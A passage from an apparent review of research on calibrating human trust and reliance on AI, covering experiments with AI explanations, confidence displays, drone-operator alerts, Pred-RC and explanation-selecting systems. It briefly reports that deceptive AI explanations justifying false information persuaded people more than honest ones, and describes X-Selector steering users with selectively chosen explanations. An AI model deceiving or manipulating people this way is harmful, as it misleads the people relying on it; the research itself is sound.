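In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which stood at 49%.

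The students also saw on screen that the AI's overall accuracy was about 76%, but this was a poor guide to the choices they faced. The figure averaged two systems, one right about 88% of the time and the other right on 10 of 16 puzzles. More importantly, it included cases where the student and the AI agreed, so the student didn't have to decide whom to believe. Based on the published percentages, the AI was right only about 52% of the time when the two disagreed.

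In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each tried ten difficult puzzles. One group worked without AI and solved 24.6% of them. The other four groups saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for each option. All four solved more than half of the puzzles, but none of these additions produced significantly better results than the answers alone.

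Students who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. This gap is not strong evidence against explanations, because recovery from errors did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.055) and the answers came from different systems. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the explained answers, and a specialised neural network supplied those with probabilities. To count as correcting an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and then find the right one among the remaining seven, which was hard, so the uncorrected errors may include wrong answers that students rejected.

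The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students each answered ten questions with ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
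| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations reduced both kinds of error, and the students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI's own accuracy of 60%. About two-thirds of their gain over students who saw only the AI's answers came from accepting more right answers, and the rest from correcting more wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is clear, but the gain in correcting errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a copying mistake.

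Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked better for logic because both the questions and the explanations were in words. A student can check a verbal argument directly against the text of the question, but must turn a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. This reason is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their AI models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

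### Why explanations can persuade without informing

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the reasons may look equally good to someone who can't check them. In an online experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The deceptive explanations justified false information, and an ordinary mistake may be less convincing. Still, the result shows that people cannot safely treat persuasiveness as a sign of accuracy.

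Experience with a task may not prevent AI explanations from making people's decisions worse. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The evaluators made worse decisions when the AI gave reasons than when it only made a recommendation. The merit of a new proposal is hard to verify on the spot, so they may have rarely challenged a well-argued recommendation.

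People may also mistake a feeling of understanding for good calibration. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who felt they understood a system tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to believe their trust matched its performance. The survey measured only these perceptions, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust did match the system's performance. A persuasive explanation could improve all three ratings without helping people catch any mistakes, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that explanations work.

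Rehman also cites earlier research suggesting that explanations are useful mainly to the extent that they let people verify an answer. This would explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Readers can check a step in a logical argument, but when they see a bar chart of the factors behind an income prediction, they can't tell whether the model weighed those factors correctly unless they know how the factors relate to income.

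### Turning a confidence score into a decision

Users can read a confidence score without following an argument, but the score helps only if it is accurate. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than students who saw only its answers. The way Cohen and colleagues chose the questions probably contributed to this, because even a well-calibrated model can look badly overconfident on ten questions picked so that it gets four wrong.

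Even reliable uncertainty estimates can improve accuracy only slightly. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people became much more accurate when they saw an AI's predictions, and slightly more accurate again when they also saw its uncertainty about each case (p = 0.049). Their confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty.

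To use the score well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right. Suppose an AI reports 40% confidence in its answer to one of the eight-option puzzles. Students working alone solved only about 25% of these puzzles, so most of them should accept the answer even though 40% is low. People may instead go by how sure they feel. In the first puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% if they had been most confident. This would be sensible only if their confidence tracked their accuracy on such puzzles.

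Under-reliance is also easier for users to avoid than over-reliance, because accepting a confident answer takes no skill, while correcting a doubtful one means finding a better answer. This may be why confidence displays reduced under-reliance more readily in the experiments on predicting incomes.

Cohen and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that people still under-rely on AI a good deal even when they can see its probabilities. The researchers applied a simple rule to the answers of students who had seen the probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer if the AI's first choice led its second by more than a set margin, and otherwise kept the student's. It used only numbers that the students had on their screens. It accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, compared with 75.8% for the students, and raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. It corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than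 the students had, 31.2% against 37.5%, so the whole improvement came from less under-reliance. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same answers, so it might do less well on new ones.

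## Drone operators warned when they over-rely or under-rely

Confidence displays made people more willing to accept good advice but rarely made them more cautious about bad advice. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, thought that people might stop paying attention to a display once they were in the habit of using or avoiding a system. Their method, adaptive trust calibration, keeps the display but also monitors the user's choices and interrupts when a series of them looks wrong. They tested it in 2020 on people operating simulated drones, and knew of no earlier study that had prompted people this way.

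### Inferring trust from choices

The method applies to work in which a person repeatedly chooses between letting a system do a task and doing it by hand. Okamura and Yamada define three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the system does the task correctly, which is its reliability.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto, which is the user's trust.
- P_man is the chance that the user does the task correctly by hand.

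Over-trust usually means P_trust > P_auto, and under-trust P_trust < P_auto, but P_trust is hard to measure while people work. Questionnaires interrupt the task, and tracking heart rate or brain activity usually takes special equipment. Okamura and Yamada therefore infer trust from the choice. A person who picks "auto" presumably thinks the system is more likely to succeed than they are, and a person who picks "manual" presumably thinks the opposite. This gives two conditions that a program can check:

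- Over-trust: the person chooses "auto" although P_man > P_auto.
- Under-trust: the person chooses "manual" although P_man < P_auto.

If people judge their own ability correctly, choosing "auto" in the first case implies that P_trust > P_man > P_auto, so they also over-trust the system in the usual sense. This inference can fail if they misjudge their ability. Suppose a drone is right 50% of the time and its operator believes this, but expects to be right only 40% of the time by hand when the true figure is 86%. The operator chooses "auto" and the method classifies this as over-trust, although the operator's trust in the drone is calibrated.

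The method detects over-reliance and under-reliance, so it can also miss over-trust that doesn't lead to a wrong choice. Someone who is right 60% of the time may believe that a system's accuracy is 95% when it is actually 70%. Choosing "auto" is still correct, so no alert appears.

### The detector

The program flags a choice that gives the task to the weaker party. It shows a cue if the current choice is flagged and at least one of the previous two was flagged for the same error. An operator who should be working by hand and chooses "auto", "manual", "auto" gets a cue after the third choice. One who chooses "auto" only at every third checkpoint never gets a cue, because each bad choice follows two sound ones.

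The program gives a cue only after it detects a pattern, so the earliest cues in the experiments came at the third checkpoint after the weather changed. Each cue appeared just after the person pressed the button, so it was about a choice they had already made.

To flag over-reliance or under-reliance, the program needs information about whether the person or the drone performs worse. Okamura and Yamada set this in advance by making the drone better than people in good weather and worse in bad weather. In bad weather, the detector in their first experiment simply alerted anyone who used the automatic inspection twice within three checkpoints.

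### A drone that gets worse in a storm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online, aged 20 to 69, to steer a simulated drone along a route and check the road for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could choose an automatic inspection, which showed the drone's result with a photograph of the road for three seconds, or examine a photograph themselves. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. The instructions told participants that manual inspection succeeded 75% of the time on average and that the drone was very reliable, though the weather could affect it. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

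Participants completed three practice checkpoints, then six in good weather, where the drone was right 90% of the time. When a thunderstorm began, with a darkened screen and the sound of thunder, the drone's reliability dropped to 50%, as the indicator showed. People who inspected by hand were right 86% of the time in the storm, no worse than before.

One group had only the indicator, while the other four also received a cue whenever the detector found over-reliance. The visual cue was a red warning triangle, and the audio cue was a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz. The verbal cue was a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea". The last cue was a cartoon drone with an unhappy face.

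Many participants steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time, so the analysis covers 116 people. The table gives group averages, and its storm figures cover checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Group | People | Manual share, good weather | Manual share, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Indicator and triangle | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
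| Indicator and tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Indicator and speech balloon | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Indicator and cartoon | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Among people with only the indicator, the manual share rose from 0.15 to 0.22, which was not significant, even though the darkness and thunder were also signs that something had changed. The share rose significantly in all four groups with cues.

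However, a significant change in one group but not in another does not establish that the two groups differ. When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups directly, only people with the speech balloon inspected by hand significantly more often than people with no cue. The balloon also did significantly better than the cartoon, but not significantly better than the triangle or the tone. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), a paper on teams of people and robots, cites Okamura and Yamada as showing that verbal cues work better than audible and visual ones. The averages are consistent with that claim, but the balloon's advantage over the triangle and the tone could be due to chance.

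The groups may also have differed before any cue could take effect. At the third checkpoint of the storm, 48% of the people assigned to the balloon met the detector's condition, compared with 78% of those assigned to the triangle. According to Okamura and Yamada, no cues had appeared in the storm before then, so the balloon group probably happened to include more people who were already switching to manual inspection. The balloon still seems to have had an effect of its own, because by the fifteenth checkpoint only 7% of its group still met the condition, compared with 56% for the triangle and 63% for the cartoon.

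### Where the extra accuracy came from

In this experiment, d′ measures how well the final answers, whether given by the person or the drone, separated roads with potholes from roads without them. It does not measure how well people told the drone's right answers from its wrong ones. d′ was 0.38 with no cue and 0.92 with the balloon, a significant difference.

The result for accuracy is less certain. In the storm, the balloon group was right 72% of the time and the group without cues 60%, but Okamura and Yamada found no significant effect of group on accuracy (p = 0.18). Judging by the published standard errors, the 12-point gap is about twice its standard error. That would be suggestive if the study had only two groups, but it is weak evidence with five groups and ten possible comparisons between them.

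A short calculation explains the gap. In the storm, people were right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, so a group's expected accuracy depends on how the two shared the work:

- No cue: 0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.50 ≈ 0.58
- Speech balloon: 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 ≈ 0.73

These predictions are close to the observed 0.60 and 0.72. The balloon group did better because its members did more inspections by hand, and nothing suggests that they became better at spotting the drone's mistakes. A group that did every storm inspection by hand would have been right about 86% of the time, so the balloon group achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

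Pushing everyone towards manual work was right here because the drone performed worse than people throughout the storm. The same push could do harm with a system that is excellent on some cases and poor on others.

### Hurry as another reason to choose "auto"

The time limit gave participants a reason to use the drone's automatic inspection regardless of how much they trusted it. Their goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. The researchers had allowed 10 seconds for an automatic inspection, 15 for a manual one and 10 to reach the next checkpoint. On those estimates, 22 manual inspections would take 550 seconds, so a participant who wanted to finish could do at most 14 by hand. Someone who chose "auto" to save time would have triggered the same cue as someone who trusted the drone too much.

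Okamura and Yamada reply that people who received cues inspected more by hand despite the extra time, so the difference in speed cannot have had a critical influence. This shows that a cue can outweigh a wish to hurry, but it doesn't rule out that the people without cues were hurrying. Some of them may have understood the indicator.

### Why the indicator was not enough

Okamura and Yamada explain the result with a model in which people perceive information, understand it, predict what will follow and then adapt. People who had only the indicator may have noticed it drop without working out what that meant for their next choice. A cue that appears right after a choice makes that connection easier to see.

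The same idea could explain why the balloon worked best. Its text mentioned the choice, while the triangle indicated only that something was wrong. The tone may have been hard to hear over the thunder and the drone. Okamura and Yamada tentatively suggest that a cue should be easy to notice and hint at what to do next.

The argument that a settled habit keeps people from new evidence fits this experiment less well. Each automatic inspection came with a photograph of the road, so people who relied on the drone could, in principle, see it miss a pothole. They lacked experience of their own accuracy, but the instructions had at least given them an average for it.

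Okamura and Yamada present the result as inconsistent with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots. But that study compared a changing display with a fixed figure, whereas everyone in the drone experiment had a changing indicator. People without it might have relied on the drone even more. The displays also differed in content, since the pilots saw how confident the aid was in its current diagnosis, while the drone operators saw how reliable the drone generally was in the current weather.

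### Reliability that rises as well as falls

A cue that only discourages reliance might make people suspicious of a system in all conditions. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, therefore tested cues against both over-reliance and under-reliance. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three phases of eight. The weather was stormy only in the middle phase for some people, and only in the first and last phases for others. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a preliminary test, 32 other people who did every inspection manually were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm.

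Everyone again saw the indicator. Within each weather order, one group also received the speech balloon, which could now appear, with the same wording, when people inspected too much by hand in good weather or too much automatically in a storm. The table shows the share of inspections that people did by hand, which ideally would be low in good weather and high in storms.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
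|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: indicator only | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, storm, good: indicator and balloon | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Storm, good, storm: indicator only | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Storm, good, storm: indicator and balloon | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

When good weather came first, people without the balloon alerts behaved much the same throughout, while people with them did half of the storm inspections by hand and returned to the drone when the weather improved. This suggests that the alerts had not left the people who saw them with a general distrust of the drone.

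The evidence for the alerts is weaker where a storm came first. During the storm, the balloon group did 45% of inspections by hand and the other group 46%, so the alerts had no visible effect on how people divided the work. When the weather improved, both groups appropriately did less manual inspection, but the drop was significant only in the balloon group.

In the last storm, the group without cues also adjusted significantly, from 0.32 to 0.63. Okamura and Yamada suggest that 16 inspections were enough for these people to learn how the drone behaved. If so, the indicator may work, but slowly, and the main benefit of an alert may be that people adapt sooner. The group that started in good weather saw only one storm, so the experiment can't show whether its members would have adapted in a second one.

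Okamura and Yamada also argue that the balloon made performance more robust. In the groups that started in good weather, d′ fell significantly when the storm came for people without the balloon, from 1.67 to 1.02. For people with it, the drop from 1.46 to 1.29 was not significant. Part of this contrast is because the balloon group started lower. Okamura's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), gives different storm figures, 1.12 without the balloon and 1.25 with it, which halves the gap between the groups from 0.27 to 0.13.

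Correcting under-reliance also brought little practical benefit, because people were nearly as good as the drone in good weather. Based on accuracy in the preliminary test, the groups that started in a storm would be expected to answer 86.4% correctly in the good-weather phase without the balloon and 86.9% with it. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether an alert can reduce under-reliance than on whether doing so is worth an interruption.

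Participants were under less time pressure than in the first experiment, since they had 20 minutes and took about nine on average. Some pressure remained because they were told, on the instruction screen reproduced in Okamura's thesis, that their score would depend on completion time as well as correctness.

### Taking over from an autopilot

Checking potholes involves separate decisions with pauses between them. In the third study in Okamura's thesis, people had to decide continuously whether to fly the drone themselves. The drone followed a 10-kilometre course on autopilot, and participants could take over at any moment with the arrow keys. The autopilot resumed control 1.5 seconds after the last key press.

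The participants no longer made single choices that the program could flag, so it sampled who was flying every 0.12 seconds and averaged the samples over 12 seconds. It treated the person as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had flown for more than half of that time. The program showed a text message if the weather favoured the other pilot, whether human or autopilot. The autopilot's measured reliability was 0.93 in the first stretch of good weather, 0.69 in the storm and 0.91 in the second stretch of good weather. Twenty other people who flew entirely by hand scored about 0.80 throughout.

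Of the 36 people who started the study, 32 finished it. This time the larger problem was under-reliance. Without messages, people flew by hand 67% of the time in the first good weather, 69% in the storm and 57% in the second good weather, and neither change was significant. With messages, people flew by hand 51%, 74% and 48% of the time, and both changes were significant.

The reliability indicator was on the screen throughout, but participants seem to have paid more attention to what the drone was doing. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% said they had taken over when they thought it was about to leave the course. A display of general reliability may therefore fail to prevent either over-reliance or under-reliance. In the pothole task, people used a drone that the indicator rated as poor, and in the flying task they overrode an autopilot that it rated as good.

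People who received messages while flying with the autopilot strayed an average of 2.39 metres from the centre line, compared with 3.51 metres for those who flew with it but received no messages. The autopilot alone strayed 2.72 metres, and people flying entirely by hand strayed 3.06 metres. On average, the group with messages did better than both the autopilot alone and people flying by hand, and the group without messages did worse than both. But the difference between the groups with and without messages fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and they had only 15 and 17 people.

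The alerts were also frequent. The program presented messages at an average rate of 0.38 in the first stretch of good weather and 0.30 in the second. Messages that frequent are close to a second continuous display. Okamura also found the text less effective than in the pothole experiments, and suggests that reading while flying added to the workload. A sound or a symbol might suit this task better, although the balloon had done best when people had time to read it.

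### Adding an alert to a display

In a later journal article, Okamura and Yamada (2020) conclude that their cues promote calibration "more effectively than a traditional system transparency approach". The experiments support the narrower claim that adding an alert to a standing indicator can improve calibration. Because every group saw the indicator, the results can't show whether an alert would work without one, or how much the indicator contributed. A full comparison would also need a group with only the alert and a group with neither.

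The experiments don't isolate the effect of timing either, because no group received the same message at random moments. The wording also complicates the comparison with the indicator. People had only two buttons, so a message questioning their choice of one effectively advised them to press the other. The indicator showed only how reliable the drone was, and people had to compare that with their own ability. A constantly displayed line of text that read "Manual inspection is likely to be more accurate in this weather" might have worked as well as the balloon. In their 2020 conference paper, Okamura and Yamada call for tests of other cues and timings.

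A simpler alert might also have worked. The storm made the drone perform worse than people for every participant, so the system could have sent everyone a single message when the storm began, without tracking their choices. That message would have reached people sooner, but it would also have bothered those who had already switched to manual inspection. Until someone compares the two kinds of alert, it's hard to say what monitoring the user adds to monitoring the weather.

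It is also unclear whether the alerts changed anyone's trust, since a participant who obeyed the balloon without trusting the drone any less would look the same as one who had reconsidered. According to Okamura's thesis, the message in the flying study was deliberately indirect, to make people think again and not follow it blindly. Asking people during the task how reliable they thought the drone was would have helped to check this, as would a final phase without alerts to see whether the better choices lasted.

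Related work on uncrewed vehicles supports the idea that showing operators more information is not enough on its own. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each mission with the help of an automated adviser. A fuller display of the adviser's reasoning raised acceptance of its correct advice from about 86% to 91%, but rejection of its wrong advice barely changed (72% and 73%). The fuller display therefore reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

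An alternative to interrupting people is to let them ask for more information. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tried this in two experiments with 73 and 88 people. They reasoned that people who asked for the fuller display would study it more carefully. Participants asked for it on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult.

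Letting participants choose the display did not help them use the advice more accurately than fixing either display. Between a sixth and a quarter of them never asked for the fuller display. This fits Okamura and Yamada's view that the prompt has to come from outside, but only loosely, because the fuller display did not improve overall accuracy in these two experiments even when everyone saw it. The fixed fuller display did have a benefit when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of their earlier studies.

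### Knowing who is better at the task

In the experiments, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability (P_auto) and measured people's average performance (P_man). A detector used outside the experiments would have to estimate both. Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating P_auto from models of the system's sensors and algorithms, and P_man from the task and conditions or from practice runs.

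For the storm, they relied partly on earlier findings that people recognised blurred and noisy images better than the best neural networks of the time. Such rankings change as the software improves. A detector still based on the assumption that people are better in poor visibility could steer operators away from a system that now outperforms them.

Averages also hide differences between people. Scores in the preliminary pothole test had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around the good-weather average of 83%. Much of that spread was probably luck in a short test, but some people must have been more accurate than the drone, at 88%. An alert about under-reliance would have been a false alarm for them. The experiments didn't test a deliberately wrong detector, so they don't show how quickly people would stop heeding one.

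If a program can determine whether the person or the automation is better at a task, it could simply assign the task to the better one. Okamura answers that the user is responsible for the outcome and must therefore make the final decision. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it means the person has to judge the alert too. Okamura also argues that trust in the monitoring program is not an issue because users don't know it exists. This is hard to accept when users keep seeing messages that question their choices. People who find those messages wrong a few times are likely to discount them, whatever they think is producing them.

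A further difficulty is that the more accurate option is not always the better one. Automation can also save time and effort, and Okamura and Yamada propose to allow for this by comparing expected utilities instead of probabilities of success. For each option, the expected utility is

EU = P × (value of success) + (1 − P) × (value of failure),

where P is P_auto or P_man. Suppose a correct inspection is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, but the effort of inspecting by hand costs 0.4 either way. In the storm, manual inspection is then worth 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × (−0.4) = 0.46, and automatic inspection is worth 0.50. Choosing the drone would be reasonable, and the alert from the original detector would be mistaken. Okamura and Yamada have not tested this version. It would require the designer to know what each user's time and effort are worth, and to decide whether those preferences should count when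 a mistake could hurt someone else.

Okamura's thesis limits the method to tasks that the person and the system can both do, and in which the person repeatedly chooses between them, such as baggage screening or a doctor's reading of medical images. It excludes patients who consult an AI doctor, because they can accept or reject the diagnosis but can't make one themselves. Many people who ask an AI system for advice also can't work out the answer themselves.

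Even where the method applies, it acts only after a run of poor choices. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, tried to predict over-trust one step ahead, using data from the first pothole experiment. Their statistical model links the drone's performance, the person's performance, earlier choices and earlier cues. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 57–59% for standard time-series forecasting methods. All of its predictions of over-trust were correct, but it missed 28% of over-trust cases.

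Those figures call for some caution because Kaneko and Yamada describe data from 96 people with cues and 96 without, which does not match the five groups in the original experiment. The model also needs the same information about who is better at the task. Kaneko and Yamada plan to show a cue whenever the model predicts that over-trust or under-trust is about to occur, but they had not yet tested whether this would prevent it. They also ask what a system should do when someone ignores a cue, and doubt that repeating it until the person responds is good enough.

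## Systems that choose when to report their confidence

Okamura and Yamada's drone detector gives a cue only after a person has made at least two poor choices. Two later methods can act before the first poor choice. Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator) shows an AI's confidence when it predicts that doing so will bring the person's reliance closer to the AI's actual reliability. In event-triggered self-assessment, a robot recalculates and reports its confidence when events no longer match its predictions.

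### Predicting the effect of a cue

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, argue against showing confidence all the time because a robot that states its confidence aloud before every task may annoy people, and because the drone experiments suggested that people pay little attention to an indicator that is always there. They also object that the drone detector only counts wrong choices and doesn't account for how similar the tasks are. Someone who has just seen an AI fail will probably doubt it more on similar tasks than on different ones.

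Pred-RC is for work in which a person decides, task by task, whether to use the AI. It needs three probabilities:

- P_AI is the chance that the AI does the task correctly.
- R_cue is the predicted chance that the person hands over the task if they see the AI's confidence.
- R_none is the predicted chance that they hand it over if they don't.

The program shows the cue if doing so should narrow the gap between reliance and reliability by more than a set threshold:

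|R_none − P_AI| − |R_cue − P_AI| > threshold.

The inequality in the published formula is reversed, which contradicts the paper's explanation and examples. With a threshold of zero, the program shows every cue that should help at all, and it leaves out more cues as the threshold rises.

In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted that the participant would hand over the task 65.7% of the time with the cue and 34.9% of the time without it. The cue would therefore narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's predicted chance of relying on it from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant chose the AI, which was right.

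The predictions come from a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes the current task and a history of earlier tasks, cues and choices. The history also records whether the person's own answers matched the AI's. For each new task, the program runs the network twice, once with the cue and once with it blanked out.

### Fewer cues without worse decisions

Fukuchi and Yamada tested Pred-RC on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to type the five characters themselves or let the AI do it. The images came in four styles, but the researchers had trained the AI on only two. It read 90.0% of the images correctly in one of those styles, 59.8% in the other, and none in the two styles it wasn't trained on. Across the mix of images used, it was right about half of the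 time.

To train the prediction model, the researchers collected choices from 151 people who saw the AI's confidence on a random selection of images, ranging from none to all of them. In cross-validation, the model predicted 81.6% of people's choices correctly.

Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC at thresholds that produced different numbers of cues. The researchers scored their choices with an F-score, which is high only if people hand over most of the tasks the AI can do and few that it can't. When cues appeared at random, the score fell as they became rarer, but with Pred-RC it hardly changed. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.007).

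The random-cue group consisted of the 151 people who had supplied the training data. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The experiment also provides no evidence that selective cues lead to better decisions than constant ones. Pred-RC's advantage over random cues was largest when cues were rare and shrank as they became more common. Pred-RC let people make about equally good decisions with fewer cues.

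Participants may have needed cues less in this task than they would in most others. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 said they had relied on features of the image, such as a blue background, and only six mentioned the confidence figures. Once people had learned which styles the AI could read, they could often predict for themselves when it would succeed. Leaving out cues would probably do more harm in tasks where nothing visible indicates that the AI is likely to make a mistake.

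Participants also saw the AI's raw confidence rather than its chance of success. In the worked example, they would have seen a confidence of 63% for an image that the AI had an 85.4% chance of reading correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada had tried showing the chance of success in a pilot experiment, but the raw confidence guided people better, perhaps because the calculated chances were nearly all close to 0% or 100%. A cue that isn't well calibrated can evidently still help people if they learn to read it. One participant worked out that the AI was likely to succeed when the figure was above 50%.

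### When the prediction is wrong

In the worked example, Pred-RC was set to show cues on only about 20% of images, so its threshold was high and it showed none for the first five. The participant gave the first three to the AI, which got them all wrong, and then typed the fourth and fifth by hand, although the AI could have read the fifth.

For that fifth image, the model predicted a 96.2% chance of handing over with the cue and 95.6% without it. The cue could narrow the gap between this prediction and the AI's chance of success by at most 0.6 points, so the program left it out. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to predict that people would trust the AI with blue images, and gave too little weight to the failures this participant had just seen.

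Mistakes of this kind are hard to discover while the system is in use. If the program predicts that a cue will make no difference, it withholds the cue, so no data show whether the cue would have worked. Occasionally giving a cue at random would provide that evidence, but some of these cues would be unnecessary.

Another weakness is that the rule ignores how good the person is at the task, which Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge as an important limitation. Participants were right on 84.4% of the images they did by hand. If that figure holds for the image in the worked example, handing it to an AI with an 85.4% chance of success would hardly improve accuracy. A measure that takes the person's own chance of success, P_man, into account would be

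expected gain in accuracy = (R_cue − R_none) × (P_AI − P_man).

For the worked example, this is 0.308 × 0.010, or about 0.003. The cue scored high on Pred-RC's measure, but it would yield roughly one extra right answer in 300 such images and save some typing.

The rule can even encourage the wrong choice. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of success on an image and the person has an 84.4% chance. Pred-RC favours cues that bring the person's chance of handing the image to the AI close to 60%. Together, they would then get about 70% of such images right, whereas the person alone would get 84.4% right. Spain and Bliss's students lost accuracy through similar matching. The AI had a middling chance of success on few images in the CAPTCHA experiment, so this flaw probably had little effect there.

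### From calibrating reliance to steering decisions

The same researchers have since used predicted effects to choose among explanations. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, had people trade one company's shares for 60 simulated days, with an AI that predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. Each day the system could show any of 512 combinations of three heat maps and six sentences supporting the three predictions. Their method, X-Selector, predicts what the user would do after seeing each combination and picks the one that should bring the user's trade closest to what a separate program recommends, without showing the recommendation.

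Pred-RC can try to lower reliance when the AI is likely to fail, but X-Selector always pushes users towards the recommended trade, so it does not calibrate trust in the sense of matching reliance to reliability. In a period when the AI's predictions were right 75% of the time, X-Selector's users followed the recommendations more closely, and the results suggested that they also traded better than people who saw only the explanations for the AI's most likely prediction. Fukuchi and Yamada report this benefit only for the period of high accuracy. When the AI was right a third of the time, no better than chance, people in a preliminary experiment did best if they saw all nine explanations, including those for predictions that the AI considered less likely. Selecting explanations can remove the opposing arguments that people need when the AI is wrong.

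People also differ in how they respond to such steering. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, re-examined a trading experiment in which a robot emphasised selected explanations with its voice, arm and lights. They sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded:

- Sixteen followed the recommended trades closely and earned the most.
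- Ten traded little and earned the second most.
- Fourteen followed the recommendations but reacted too slowly when the program suggested selling quickly.
- Eleven went against the recommendations in the first half and did worst.

Fukuchi and Yamada think this variety shows that the robot left people free to decide, and they suggest a stronger push for the slow group and a weaker one for those who resisted. But the variety could equally mean that the emphasis had little effect on many people. All the recommendations were also good, so the experiment could not show whether people would use their freedom to avoid bad ones, which the researchers say should be tested.

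### A robot that reassesses itself after a surprise

Event-triggered self-assessment uses a system-state trigger, which monitors only the robot and its surroundings. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, consider a supervisor who watches a search-and-rescue robot remotely and decides when to take over driving. A confidence report from the start of the mission can go out of date as soon as debris falls across the route.

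Their method works as follows:

1. Before setting off, the robot simulates the task several times and stores where it expects to be at each moment.
2. It uses the simulated outcomes to calculate its confidence in meeting a target, such as arriving within 60 seconds of driving, and reports this to the supervisor.
3. During the task, it repeatedly compares what it observes with the stored predictions.
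4. If the two differ enough, it simulates the rest of the task from its current position, including any new obstacles it has detected, and reports its confidence again.

The robot measures the difference with a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. The index is close to 1 when things go as predicted and close to 0 when they don't. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will be 4 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it is only 2 metres along. If the predictions follow a normal curve, the total probability of positions more than 2 metres off in either direction is about 0.046, which is the index. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would make a new assessment because the index is below it.

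The confidence figure is not simply the chance of success. It comes from a framework that Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. Let G be the average amount by which the simulated runs beat the target, counting runs that miss it as zero, and L the average amount by which they miss it, counting the others as zero. The score is

(G − L) / (G + L),

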